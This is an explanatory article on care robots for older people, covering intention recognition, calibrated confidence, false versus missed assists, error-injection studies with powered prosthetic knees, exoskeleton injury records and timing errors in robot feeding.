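# Care robots that misread older people: what goes wrong, and how calibrated uncertainty and safety assurance reduce the harm

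## What does it mean for a care robot to recognise an intention?

A care robot is a machine that helps an older, ill or disabled person with daily life, or helps the people who look after that person. Japan's economy ministry counts a machine as a robot only if it senses information, makes a decision based on it, and takes a physical action in response. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese nursing homes, uses that definition. A walking frame that measures how hard its user pushes and changes speed to match is a robot by this definition, but an ordinary electric hoist is not, because a carer does the sensing and deciding.

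Much of the interest in care robots comes from a shortage of staff. People aged 65 and over made up 29.3% of Japan's population in 2024, and Eggleston and colleagues cite estimates that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Besides lifting and fetching, a human carer notices that a resident is about to stand up, or that he has pushed his plate away because he is full rather than because he wants the other dish. A robot that takes over some of her work needs some substitute for that noticing. Engineers call this substitute intention recognition, which means inferring from sensor data or speech what a person is about to do, is trying to achieve or wants done.

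### The machines

Some care robots move with the user's body. *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reviews two examples. One is a Honda device that people with weak muscles wear at the hip. The other is PAMM, a motorised walker and walking stick from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose wheels respond mainly to force sensors. Robot arms feed people or help them dress. The German space agency's EDAN puts an arm on a wheelchair, and the user steers it with a joystick or electrical signals from the muscles or brain. Lifting robots, also called transfer aids, move a person between bed, chair and bath.

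Other machines have less physical contact with people. Mobile robots deliver medicines, meals or reminders in a home or ward. Companion robots talk, play games or respond to touch, as does PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises PARO as a medical device, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026).

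*Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026) divides care robots into assistive robots, which do physical tasks, and socially assistive robots. This distinction is useful for studying errors because the consequences of misreading someone differ between the two types. A feeding arm applies force to the person's body or puts food in the wrong place, whereas a reminder robot says the wrong thing or stays silent.

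### From a signal to an action

Suppose an older woman with a tremor is sitting at her kitchen table and reaches for a cup of tea. Her pill box is beside the cup. A robot arm at the edge of the table can steady the cup, slide the cup or the pill box towards her, ask her a question, or keep still.

*Review of sEMG for Exoskeleton Robots* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) divides a wearable arm robot into perception, decision and control systems. The same division fits the arm on the table, but it helps to split the decision system in two, because estimating an intention and acting on that estimate are different jobs.

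The robot starts by collecting sensor data. A camera tracks the woman's wrist and the direction of her gaze, a microphone picks up speech, and perhaps a band of electrodes on her forearm records the electrical activity of the muscles. The choice of sensor determines how early the robot can detect a movement. Zhang and colleagues explain that muscle signals change before the arm moves, whereas force, angle and acceleration sensors register a movement only once it has begun, and computing and the motors then add further delays. But muscle signals are weak, usually between 100 and 2,000 microvolts, and the heartbeat, nearby equipment or an electrode slipping on the skin can contaminate them. A tremor is also muscle activity, so the electrodes record it together with the reach.

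Next, software uses the signals to estimate that the woman probably wants the cup but may want the pill box. A decision rule then uses this estimate to choose what the arm should do, including doing nothing. Finally, the motors move or the loudspeaker plays. The woman reacts to whatever happens, and the robot uses her reaction as new evidence. If the arm slides the cup forward and she flinches, the cameras record a movement that the robot caused.

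A failure can start at any of these stages. For example, the robot may estimate the person's intention correctly but move its arm too fast. Most of the harm described below, however, begins with a wrong estimate or a decision rule that relies too heavily on a weak one.

### Movement, goal and wish

"What does she intend?" has more than one answer, even for a cup of tea.

An intention at the level of movement, such as being about to straighten an elbow, lasts a fraction of a second. Walking aids and powered braces work mostly with intentions of this kind, because they must predict which way the leg is about to move and how fast. The robot can check its prediction soon afterwards by detecting whether the movement follows.

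When a woman is trying to drink a cup of tea, drinking is the goal of the task, which involves a series of movements over several seconds or minutes. A recogniser can identify a movement correctly but still mistake the goal. For example, she may straighten her elbow just as she would to drink, then push the cup away because the tea is cold.

An older person may want something that no single movement shows. If she says "It's gone cold", she could be asking for fresh tea, complaining, or making a remark to whoever is in the room. The robot has to infer a wish or need from words or behaviour that often express it indirectly, and sometimes the person could not confirm the right reading if asked. Errors about wishes are therefore the hardest to count, because there is no record of what the person really wanted.

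Work on recognising intentions in elder care goes back at least to the 2000s. Alex Mihailidis and colleagues in Toronto built COACH, which used a camera to follow people with dementia as they washed their hands and played a prompt when they missed a step. Other researchers used logic-based plan recognition: they wrote everyday plans as rules, compared them with the actions detected by sensors in the home, and kept each plan that still fitted. Robots used different sensors. Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, list a walking aid that estimated the user's intended speed from force sensors and a laser rangefinder, a robotic walker that took commands by speech and gesture, and a bathing robot that combined speech and gesture with a simple rule. It accepted a command if the speech recogniser ranked it first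 and the gesture recogniser ranked it first or second. Trick and colleagues object that such methods choose a command without treating the scores as probabilities, so they cannot show how uncertain that choice is.

### Turning evidence into a probability

One way to keep track of doubt is Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before any evidence comes in. For every goal it also has a likelihood, meaning how probable the observed evidence would be if that were the goal. Multiply the two for each goal, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

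P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) ÷ Σ [P(evidence | g) × P(g)], where the sum runs over every goal g on the list.

Suppose the woman usually drinks at this hour, and her tremor carries her hand sideways, towards the pill box. A moment later she looks at the cup. With invented numbers, the calculation runs like this:

| Possible goal | Prior | Likelihood of hand path | Probability after hand path | Likelihood of gaze | Probability after gaze |
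|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink from the cup | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Take the pill box | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Push the cup away | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Based on the hand path alone, the robot assigns almost equal probabilities to tea and pills. The glance makes tea much more likely. The recogniser's answer is now "drink", and its confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) is 77%.

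Many recognisers reach their probabilities by another road. A classifier, often a neural network, learns from labelled examples to give each intention a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for drink, pill box and push away into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three scores keeps the order the same but raises the probability of "drink" to 0.87. Softmax guarantees positive numbers that sum to one, but it doesn't guarantee that answers given at 87% turn out right 87% of the time, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Both softmax and the Bayesian calculation also divide the full 100% among the listed intentions. If the woman is in fact reaching for the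 table edge because she feels dizzy, and nobody put that on the list, the recogniser will still assign all the probability to tea, pills and pushing the cup away.

Trick and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained separate classifiers for speech, gesture, gaze and the objects in view. Each classifier gave every intention a probability, and they multiplied the four probabilities for each intention, then rescaled the results to sum to one. If two classifiers each give 60% to the cup, 30% to the pill box and 10% to pushing away, multiplying and rescaling gives 78% for the cup. When classifiers disagree, the combined answer becomes less certain, as it should. In a kitchen task with a robot arm, the combined recogniser was more accurate and less uncertain than any of the four classifiers alone.

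The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the drop in uncertainty, because multiplying classifiers that agree must lower the uncertainty whether or not they are right. The method also assumes that the four sources err independently, given the true intention. This is doubtful for a person with a tremor, since one shake can disturb the hand and the head together, and the multiplication would then count it as two pieces of evidence. The data also came from few people. Sixteen speakers supplied the keywords, and one person each supplied the training examples for gesture and for gaze. The study shows that the method works in a kitchen, but it cannot show that it works for the woman at the table.

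### Two ways of being wrong

A false assist is help that the person did not intend or want, such as the arm sliding the cup towards her when she wanted it taken away. A missed assist is help withheld when the person intended or needed it, such as the arm keeping still while her hand shakes and the tea spills over her wrist. The arm makes both errors at once if it hands her the pill box when she wanted the cup.

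A single accuracy figure combines false assists with missed occasions to help, although reducing one tends to increase the other. An arm that moves only when the recogniser's confidence reaches 90% will make fewer false assists than one that moves at 50%, but it will miss more occasions to help. Which error is worse depends on the task, so nobody can choose the threshold from the recogniser's score alone. A needless reminder to drink does little harm, for example, while a needless push at the hip may cause a fall.

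### Why older people are hard to read

Zhao and colleagues note that as speech, limb movement and emotional expression decline, frail older people find it harder to convey what care they want. Each of these changes affects a different stage of recognition. Tremor makes the path of the hand less clear, as in the table above, where the evidence from the hand favoured the wrong goal. Slow, quiet or slurred speech sounds less like the voices the classifier learned from. Combining several sources of evidence helps. Trick and colleagues give the example of a speech disorder after a stroke, where gesture and gaze could compensate for unclear speech. Combining sources helps less when the same illness has affected speech, hand movement and gaze.

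When cognition fluctuates, a person's intention can change or fade, so noisy signals are not the only problem. A person with dementia may answer a question clearly in the morning and not follow it in the evening, or may reach for the cup and forget why halfway. A recogniser that adds up evidence over several seconds may then be relying on evidence of an intention the person no longer has.

People's habits also differ, and Bayes' rule accounts for them in the prior. The method of Trick and colleagues treats every intention as equally likely at the start. With equal priors, the same hand path and glance in the table give "drink" a probability of 54% instead of 77%. So a robot whose prior reflects this woman's routine does much better than one whose prior reflects only people in general. But when she breaks her routine, the strong prior makes the robot slower to move away from the old answer.

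### What is in use in late 2026

Most of the robots that older people meet need little ability to recognise intentions. Chen (2026) reports in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* that robots in a care home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, bring meals and medicines, and that a mobile shower system lets one carer bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, describe a Shenzhen nursing home where robots lead tai chi, play chess, chat and tidy tables. Both accounts come from Chinese state media and rely on the homes' managers and residents, and an analyst whom Li and colleagues interviewed said that large-scale practical use was still developing.

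Eggleston and colleagues call care robots "relatively common" in Japan and add that few other countries have adopted them widely in long-term care. In 2017, 26% of Japanese nursing homes used a robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service* (2021). The most common were monitoring systems that detect whether a resident has left the bed or fallen (14.9%), while 7.7% of homes used lifting aids and 5.3% used mobility robots. Fukuoka Prefecture surveyed care providers in October and November 2025 (*介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*). Of the 1,386 that replied, 18.6% had care robots, another 8.9% had them in part, and 58.2% had none. Only one provider in six responded, and those with robots may have been more likely to reply.

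Private homes have far fewer care robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's own body, registered 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, compared with about 20.1 million consumer robots of all kinds (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025). The count covers only a sample of makers, but the gap is too wide for sampling to explain. Some US states pay for companion robots through public health programmes (Sweatman, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, 2026).

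ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a New Hampshire pilot in which a university laboratory placed Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, with a couple who are both 59. Several times a day, the robot rolls out to the husband, who has dementia and a brain injury, reminds him to eat or drink, and asks whether he wants to exercise, adding, "Please answer yes or no." Because it asks him directly, the robot doesn't have to infer whether he wants to exercise, but this works only as long as he can follow the question and answer it.

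Robots that would have to read a person's body while touching it are mostly still in research. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that at a forum in Seoul in October 2026, a Cornell University researcher presented a feeding robot that had spent a month in a home, and a Waseda University researcher showed work on humanoids that dress people and change their posture in bed. Lifting a person with the Japanese humanoid AIREC is also still at the demonstration stage. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, but the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) describes most current uses as specialised and often dependent on a remote human operator.

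The help people want from care robots is more physical or intimate than the help now on offer. The Korea Daily also reports two surveys by Kyung Hee University. The 115 nursing-home workers surveyed most often wanted walking support to prevent falls. Among 104 people aged 65 and over, the top request was a safety check while they bathe or use the bathroom, and 31.7% were worried about a robot touching them.

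## What happens when a device that supports walking misreads its user?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which engineers deliberately made powered artificial legs misread their wearers. Much like a motorised brace for an older person, a powered knee has to infer whether the wearer is about to keep walking, stop or climb a slope, and it may get this wrong while the wearer's weight is on it. Most of the volunteers were young or middle-aged, and all could walk well, so some findings apply to frail older people better than others.

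### How a wrong guess becomes a wrong force

These legs usually have two layers of control. In the upper layer, a recogniser chooses a mode, such as level walking, standing or ramp ascent. The lower layer divides each step into phases and makes the motor behave like a spring with a damper:

torque = stiffness × (knee angle − resting angle) + damping × angular speed

Each mode has its own stiffness, resting angle and damping for each phase. If the recogniser mistakes walking for standing, the knee is too stiff or too slack until the recogniser returns to the right mode, but the leg doesn't lurch in a new direction.

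Helen Huang's group, then at the University of Rhode Island, tested the effect in 2012 on one able-bodied man, who wore a powered knee with a special adaptor. He had practised for 30 hours and walked on a treadmill with a safety harness and parallel bars. The researchers used a program that made preset errors in place of a real recogniser. It treated level walking as standing, walking up a ramp or walking down one, in each of five phases of the step, for 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The group called an error critical if the man reported that he had not felt stable.

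No error of 100 milliseconds felt unstable in any phase. The table gives the shortest error that did.

| Phase of the step | Walking mistaken for standing | Mistaken for ramp ascent | Mistaken for ramp descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stance: the heel lands and the knee bends slightly | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Late stance: the knee straightens under the body | None | 300 ms | None |
| Pre-swing: weight moves to the other leg | 200 ms | None | None |
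| Early swing: the knee bends to lift the foot | 200 ms | None | None |
| Late swing: the knee straightens for the next step | None | None | None |

Even at 300 milliseconds, nine of the fifteen errors felt stable. To find out what set the other six apart, the group calculated the mechanical work at the knee, which is the energy that the motor puts into the leg or takes out of it:

work = ∫ torque × angular speed dt

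The mechanical work change is the difference in this figure between a step with an error and a normal step. Critical errors generally produced larger changes, but the size of change that mattered depended on the phase. In early stance, a change of −0.3 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple 30 centimetres, made the man feel unstable. Before swing, a change of about −2 joules didn't bother him.

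The difference makes sense given what the leg is doing. In early stance, the knee has to bend slightly to cushion the landing. If it bends too far it buckles, and if it bends too little the body rides up over a stiff leg. In pre-swing, the other foot is already taking the weight, so the knee can be further off without upsetting the wearer's balance. Huang's group also pointed out that people's balance reflexes change in strength during a step. Pre-swing errors can still be hazardous, because when the program switched to standing in that phase, the knee did not get the energy it needed to bend, and a foot that stays low can catch on the ground.

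### Counting the errors that matter

One man's reports are thin evidence, but a larger experiment in 2014 found the same pattern. Researchers injected four types of error, measured the balance of five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees, and asked them about it. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* reports that people did not notice some of the errors, particularly brief ones and those that occurred when the leg was bearing no weight. The researchers proposed critical errors as a new measure for judging recognisers.

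A more accurate recogniser can therefore unsettle its wearer more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recogniser makes four mistakes in every 100 steps, all in late swing, and another makes two, both lasting 200 milliseconds in early stance. The second is more accurate, but it would unsettle its wearer twice in 100 steps, while the first might never do so. Developers still mostly publish accuracy. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a review of prosthetic legs controlled by muscle signals, found accuracies from 75% to 99% and concluded that it was unclear how accuracy affects the way amputees walk.

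Critical errors are hard to count because the same fault can feel different to the same person at different times. In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested seven above-knee amputees aged 23 to 71. They created 200-millisecond faults by shifting the prosthetic knee's level-ground settings towards or away from its ramp settings, to mimic a recogniser's mistake. They first adjusted the faults for each person until a given setting had received the same rating at least twice. They then used these settings to apply about 168 faults per person in random order, aiming for equal numbers at each rating level. One 40-year-old rated only 12 of 156 faults as large, despite having earlier rated about a third of the settings as large. The participants kept changing how they recovered, which probably altered both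 their ratings and the stability measurements.

So whether an error is critical depends partly on the person and the occasion. The wearer can't rate each error mid-step, but the device may be able to estimate the rating. Naseri and colleagues found that two measurements close to the faulty joint tracked most participants' ratings: the angular momentum of the thigh and shank about the knee, and the forward movement of pressure under the artificial foot. Measures of whole-body balance did worse, perhaps because a quick movement of the other leg can mask the fault.

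### The right answer at the wrong time

Many recognition errors occur because the device detects a change of activity too early or too late. In *Ambulation Mode Classification of Individuals with Transfemoral Amputation through A-Mode Sonomyography*, which used ultrasound to read the thigh muscles, 40% of errors began or ended within 100 milliseconds of a change. The recogniser detected some changes 662.5 milliseconds early and others 1,262.5 milliseconds late. According to *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, an error during a change of activity, for example at the top of a flight of stairs, is more likely to cause an injury than one during steady walking.

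Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, measured how early or late a powered knee can safely switch modes. Five healthy men with an average age of 28.6 and two amputees, aged 60 and 41, walked between level ground and an eight-degree ramp while the researchers switched the knee's mode at ten different points over two strides. Each person made 120 transitions. Every type of transition had a window of about three or four gait phases in which the switch made nobody feel unstable. For the able-bodied men, the window ran from the end of the last stance before the change of surface until the artificial foot landed on the new surface. When the switch came outside the window, people felt unsteady, but they all completed every transition without stopping.

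Mechanical work again explained which switches caused trouble. When the two amputees stepped onto the ramp and the knee changed mode very late, it did 0.009 joules per kilogram too little work while that leg alone carried the body, which was outside the range people had tolerated in the earlier experiments. It also did 0.122 joules per kilogram too little as the leg began to swing, but this was within the tolerated range. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, a shortfall of only 0.6 joules therefore mattered while the leg carried the body, although one of 8.5 joules did not matter as it began to swing.

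One trial with the 60-year-old shows how such an error develops. Just after he stepped onto level ground, the knee switched from ramp descent to level walking while bearing his full weight, and it bent too far. About 400 milliseconds after the switch, his whole-body angular momentum left its normal range, and he reported feeling unstable. In principle, a device could use that short delay to correct itself before the error affects the whole body, though the wearer may feel the fault sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that people reported instability in some transitions even when their whole-body angular momentum stayed normal.

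As a simple remedy, they suggest forbidding a change of mode in any phase where it would disrupt balance. A false alarm in that phase then has no effect, and the device acts on a correct prediction only once the switch is safe.

Waiting can also make the prediction more accurate, because the recogniser has more data on the movement. In another experiment, six above-knee amputees used a powered knee and ankle on ramps and short staircases, and the engineers delayed each change of mode by 90 milliseconds. In analysis of the recorded data, the delay reduced the average error rate from 1.65% to 0.43% for decisions at heel contact, and from 0.47% to 0.13% for decisions as the toe left the ground. Overall, the delay did not affect the users. This fits the 2012 experiment, in which the man still felt stable after errors of 100 milliseconds. An act-or-hold gate for tremor assistance also uses a short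 wait to get a better answer. But these six people were practised walkers, and the same delay may be too long for someone who has begun to trip.

### From recorded data to live use

Recognisers make more errors in live use than on recorded data, so error rates below 1% on recordings are less reassuring than they look. Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, tested five men aged 28 to 73 whose artificial legs connect to an implant in the thigh bone. Sensors recorded muscle activity, movement and pressure under the heel while the men walked on level ground, stairs and a ramp. The average error was 5.7% on recorded data and 11.6% in a live test later the same day. Individual averages ranged from 1.2% to 23%. The paper lists earlier studies with the same gap, including a randomised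 trial in which the error rate was 2.9% on recorded data and 7.9% live.

The oldest man's recogniser had an error of 4.8% on his recorded data, better than average, yet he was one of the two participants with the least reliable live results. The other was 48, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of age. They do show that a recogniser can perform well on a person's recorded data and still be unreliable when the same person uses it live an hour later.

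The system was also slow, recognising the change from level walking to climbing stairs an average of 1.07 seconds after a leg would ideally have switched. By then the wearer could be well into the next stride. Some of that delay comes from the method, since the system decided only at heel contact and toe-off, and a researcher marked the true transitions by pressing a key. When Ahkami and colleagues allowed a wider margin around those marks, the error rates fell. The men wore their own unpowered prosthetic legs, so wrong predictions appeared on a monitor but didn't move the leg. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the errors would have been critical, or whether the men would have adapted to a leg that acted on those errors.

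Gray, Shahabpoor and Plummer (2026), in *Design and Testing of a Wearable Lower-Limb Exoskeleton for Investigating Falls Prevention*, tested a device that pushes the leg without trying to recognise anything. Three healthy adults with an average age of 33 walked on a treadmill while the device pushed one leg forwards or backwards on randomly chosen steps. To the wearer, such a push is much like a false assist. At a torque of 12 newton-metres, forward pushes changed step length by 6–12% and backward pushes by 7.5–20%. Shortening a step resembles tripping, so the researchers found by trial and error how hard they could push backwards without risking a fall, and capped the torque there.

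In one of the three people, stride grew fairly steadily with stronger forward pushes but hardly followed the backward ones. The other two showed the reverse. Gray and colleagues conclude that a controller must account for how its particular user reacts. A limit that is safe for one wearer may therefore be wrong for another.

*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* suggests that safety is why many commercial devices have the user switch modes by hand instead of recognizing the mode automatically. The same review notes that confusing two similar modes, such as level walking and ramp ascent, is often harmless, but that being in the wrong mode while descending stairs may be harmful. Manual switching avoids errors in automatic recognition, but the user has to remember the right command at the right time, which makes it a poor fit for someone with dementia.

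### Falls and fractures with powered exoskeletons

Powered exoskeletons are motorised frames that people wear over weak or paralysed legs. They have been on the market for years, so injuries have been recorded, but few have any apparent link to intention recognition.

Falls are rare in published trials. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, a review of 15 studies, describes one trial in which three participants fell and were caught by an overhead tether. Two of them fell three times in total because of mechanical programming errors in the exoskeleton, and the third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* also found only one study with falls, apparently the same one, but attributes only one person's fall, while standing up, to programming errors.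 Such an error means that the exoskeleton moved wrongly, but not necessarily that it misjudged what the person wanted. Only 36 of the second review's 87 studies gave any information about adverse effects, so the true number of falls could be higher.

Fractures are a more consistent problem. Lifeward's *ReWalk Important Safety Information* lists limb fracture as the most common reportable event with the ReWalk exoskeleton, in fewer than 4% of users. One ReWalk model was recalled in 2017 after complaints of injury to the lower leg bones, according to US Food and Drug Administration data collected by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant broke both heel bones within the first three sessions. The researchers suspected fragile bone and the force of the heel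 striking the ground. In the randomised trial *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, two people had fractures linked to the exoskeleton when they first stood and stepped in it, without falling, although X-rays suggested that the heel bones may already have been broken.

In these cases the person presumably wanted to stand or walk and the device worked as intended, so a perfect recogniser would not have prevented the fractures. They still matter for older people, because osteoporosis is common in old age and a frame can overload a weak bone even when it moves the leg correctly.

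The 2025 recall of the Atalante X had yet another cause, which the FDA lists as "use error". Patients use this exoskeleton hands-free in rehabilitation centres, with a trained operator beside them. In April, the maker, Wandercraft (2025), warned customers about an incident involving a patient who was using the exoskeleton with a mobile patient lift. The patient did not hit the ground and was not injured, but the company acknowledged that a complete fall could have followed. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) gives the reason for the recall as a potential loss of lateral balance. Neither notice suggests that the exoskeleton had misread the patient's intention. The recall covered three devices in the United States. Until new instructions arrived, operators had to keep at least one hand on the exoskeleton's handles throughout a session.

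The wider US record is similar. The FDA's *TPLC* database, which tracks products throughout their time on the market, lists 17 adverse-event reports for powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. The most common device-problem label, used on seven reports, is for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem. Four reports had insufficient information. Other labels cover batteries, fire, wrong settings, instability and tipping over, but no label covers a misread intention.

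Incident reports can't establish that misreading is harmless, because investigators have no label for it. To identify a misreading, they would also need a log of what the device had inferred and some evidence of what the wearer wanted. Many exoskeletons run a programmed movement once the user triggers it, so they have little opportunity to misread anyone. Failure First, a research programme on robot failures, adds that incident reports give no total hours of use, so no rate can be calculated, and that manufacturers write many of the accounts. Clinical trials could fill some of these gaps, but *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, found that they too varied considerably in how they monitored and reported adverse events. Most of the events they did report were mild, such as sore skin and tired muscles.

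### Walkers and sit-to-stand aids

A robotic walker or a machine that helps someone out of a chair is closer to what most older people need than a powered knee. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) includes robotic walkers and canes, and notes that engineers still have only limited ways to recognise a user's intended movement. It identifies excessive force on skin, muscles and joints as the most relevant hazards for rehabilitation robots in general. A walker poses a further hazard because it can move away while the user is leaning on it.

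Several of the walkers described earlier infer the desired speed from how hard the user pushes. A woman who starts to fall forwards also pushes hard on the handles. If the walker treats that push as a wish to go faster, it will roll away just when she needs it to stay put. Braking can also be unsafe, since a sudden stop in mid-stride could pitch her over the frame. The prosthesis experiments suggest that engineers should look first at the moments when she has most of her weight on the handles and one foot in the air.

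With a sit-to-stand aid, the equivalent moment is when the user leaves the seat. Leaning forward might mean she wants to stand or is reaching for her glasses. A false assist could lift her before her feet are under her, and a missed assist halfway up could drop her back into the chair. Even a correctly timed lift puts a load on the legs. Failure First describes a 2024 report in which a ReWalk user's shinbone broke as the exoskeleton carried out its standing sequence, with no fall or collision.

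These scenarios follow from how the machines work, but the prosthesis studies did not measure them. Researchers could easily adapt the method used in those studies. They could deliberately introduce a wrong speed or a premature lift, of known length and force, while people wear a harness, and ask which errors they felt.

### How far the results carry over to frail older people

The mechanical findings carry over best to older people. At 25 or 85, a wrong force is more dangerous when the leg is bearing weight than when it is swinging, and a long error is worse than a short one. The link between errors and changes of terrain also applies to older people. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies of falls in old age as evidence that falls happen most often in the first three steps after the terrain changes, when recognisers also make many of their mistakes.

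The 100-millisecond result may not apply to frail older people, because it comes from one able-bodied man who had practised for 30 hours and wore a harness. Frail older people tend to react more slowly and have less strength for a recovery step, so an error that left him feeling stable could be critical for them. The study by Naseri and colleagues can't show whether a smaller fault was enough to unsettle its oldest participant, who was 71, because the researchers adjusted the faults to each person's own ratings. All seven participants also had to be free of cognitive impairment and serious illness, and able to walk at a reasonable speed without a stick.

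Amputees are in one respect a better stand-in for frail people than healthy volunteers, because they too have trouble recovering from a stumble. In one treadmill experiment with obstacles, above-knee prosthesis users recovered only 46% of the time. But part of their difficulty is that an unpowered artificial knee limits how they can respond. An older person with a brace or a walker still has her own knee and can resist a wrong push if she is strong and quick enough. The prosthesis results may therefore overstate the danger for a fairly fit user and understate it for a frail one.

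An error can also do harm without causing a fall. Naseri and colleagues point out that people's sense of how well a device works affects their fear of falling and how active they are. The experiments took place in laboratories over hours or days, so they could not measure what happens when someone feels her walker lurch once and decides to stay in her chair.

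## What goes wrong when robots feed, dress or lift people?

A person can usually let go of a walker that does something she dislikes, but it is harder to get away from a robot when its fork is in her mouth, her arm is halfway down a sleeve or her feet are off the floor. Engineers have tested robots for feeding with disabled people at real meals. The evidence on dressing and lifting is weaker. A recent dressing study used two of the researchers' healthy colleagues, and the latest lifting robot carried a mannequin. None of these studies reports a participant older than 65.

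### A bite at the wrong moment

Before a feeding robot offers a forkful of food, it has to judge whether the person is ready. If it offers the food while she is still chewing, she must hurry, turn away or take food into a full mouth, and she could choke if she has trouble swallowing. If it offers the food while she is talking, it interrupts her. Both errors are false assists. The opposite error is waiting too long, which lets her food go cold.

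Many research robots wait for the user to open her mouth, which is awkward in company. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) tries to use the cues that carers watch for. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone against the throat, which pick up chewing, talking and head movements. For training data, 14 people without motor impairments, with an average age of 26, sat strapped into a wheelchair and ate from a commercial feeding robot. Some controlled the robot's approach with a button, while a researcher secretly controlled it for others. A neural network learned to use one second of sensor data to predict how many seconds remained until the next bite.

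The robot then applies a simple rule:

move if predicted time ≤ threshold; stop if predicted time > threshold

The user sets the threshold, called assertiveness. If the network predicts a bite in five seconds, the arm moves with a six-second threshold but stays put with a four-second one. The robot repeats the decision twice a second, so it can correct a wrong start before the fork arrives.

It needs those corrections because the predictions are weak. They were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for a method that always guesses the average time. With a six-second threshold, the arm's stops and starts matched those of people who had controlled it themselves 67% of the time. Choosing the best threshold for each person afterwards raised this to 70%. An arm that always moved would have matched 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have matched about 60%. Padmanabha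 and colleagues point out that there can be several good moments for the same bite, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

People's opinions of the timing are therefore more informative. Another 15 unimpaired people, aged 19 to 28, tried the system with the threshold fixed at the middle setting. When they ate alone, 13 said that the bites came at the right time. During a conversation only eight did, the same number as for a robot that offered food every 45 seconds. One person complained that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". Another was happy to talk and eat at once, but the robot stopped because of the talking. The sensors can detect speech but not a wish to speak, and a person who is talking doesn't always want the robot to wait.

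Letting users choose the threshold may help with such differences. When two people with motor impairments tried the system at home, a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury picked the least assertive setting and a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis picked the most assertive. Both found the timing appropriate, though she rated it slightly early in company. She also said that human carers offer her food while she is talking, so false assists happen without the robot too. Each of them ate only 12 bites, and both had used the same robot arm before.

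In the laboratory trials, the system unexpectedly stopped the fork when people opened their mouths as it came close. For the home tests, the researchers made the robot finish its approach once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. This prevents those mistaken stops, but it also means that the timing system can't hold the fork back if the person coughs at the last moment, so another safeguard must do so.

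The network learned from people in their twenties, and older people may produce cues it never learned. It tends to let the arm advance when the head is still and the throat is quiet. People with dementia sometimes stop chewing with food still in their cheeks, which could produce the same sensor readings as having finished. The network's predictions, and their calibration, may therefore not hold for them.

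### Telling a spasm from a bite

Some people can't lean forward to take food, so a feeding robot has to put it inside their mouth. Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024), in *Feel the Bite*, built an arm that distinguishes four kinds of contact, because each needs a different response. If the fork bumps the lips by accident, the arm should continue gently towards its target. If the person pushes the fork with their tongue, the arm should give way and record where they wanted the food. During a spasm it should move with the person, and after a bite it should withdraw.

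If a feeding robot's arm mistakes a spasm for a bite, it pulls the fork out while the person's head is jerking and their teeth may be clamped on it. If the arm mistakes the spasm for an accidental bump, it keeps pushing towards a target that has moved. The recogniser has little time to avoid either error because it uses force readings and camera images of the face from only the first 100 milliseconds of contact.

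The researchers trained the recogniser on 3,072 contacts recorded from six people without mobility limitations, who acted out each type of contact in several ways. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the recogniser's labels that are correct with the share of real events it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| Test of the recogniser | F1 score |
|---|---|
| New contacts from the six people in the training data | 0.903 |
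| A person left out of the training data | 0.872 |
| A later, less controlled study with 14 other people | 0.719 |
| The same study, after training on about ten examples of each contact from each person | 0.772 |

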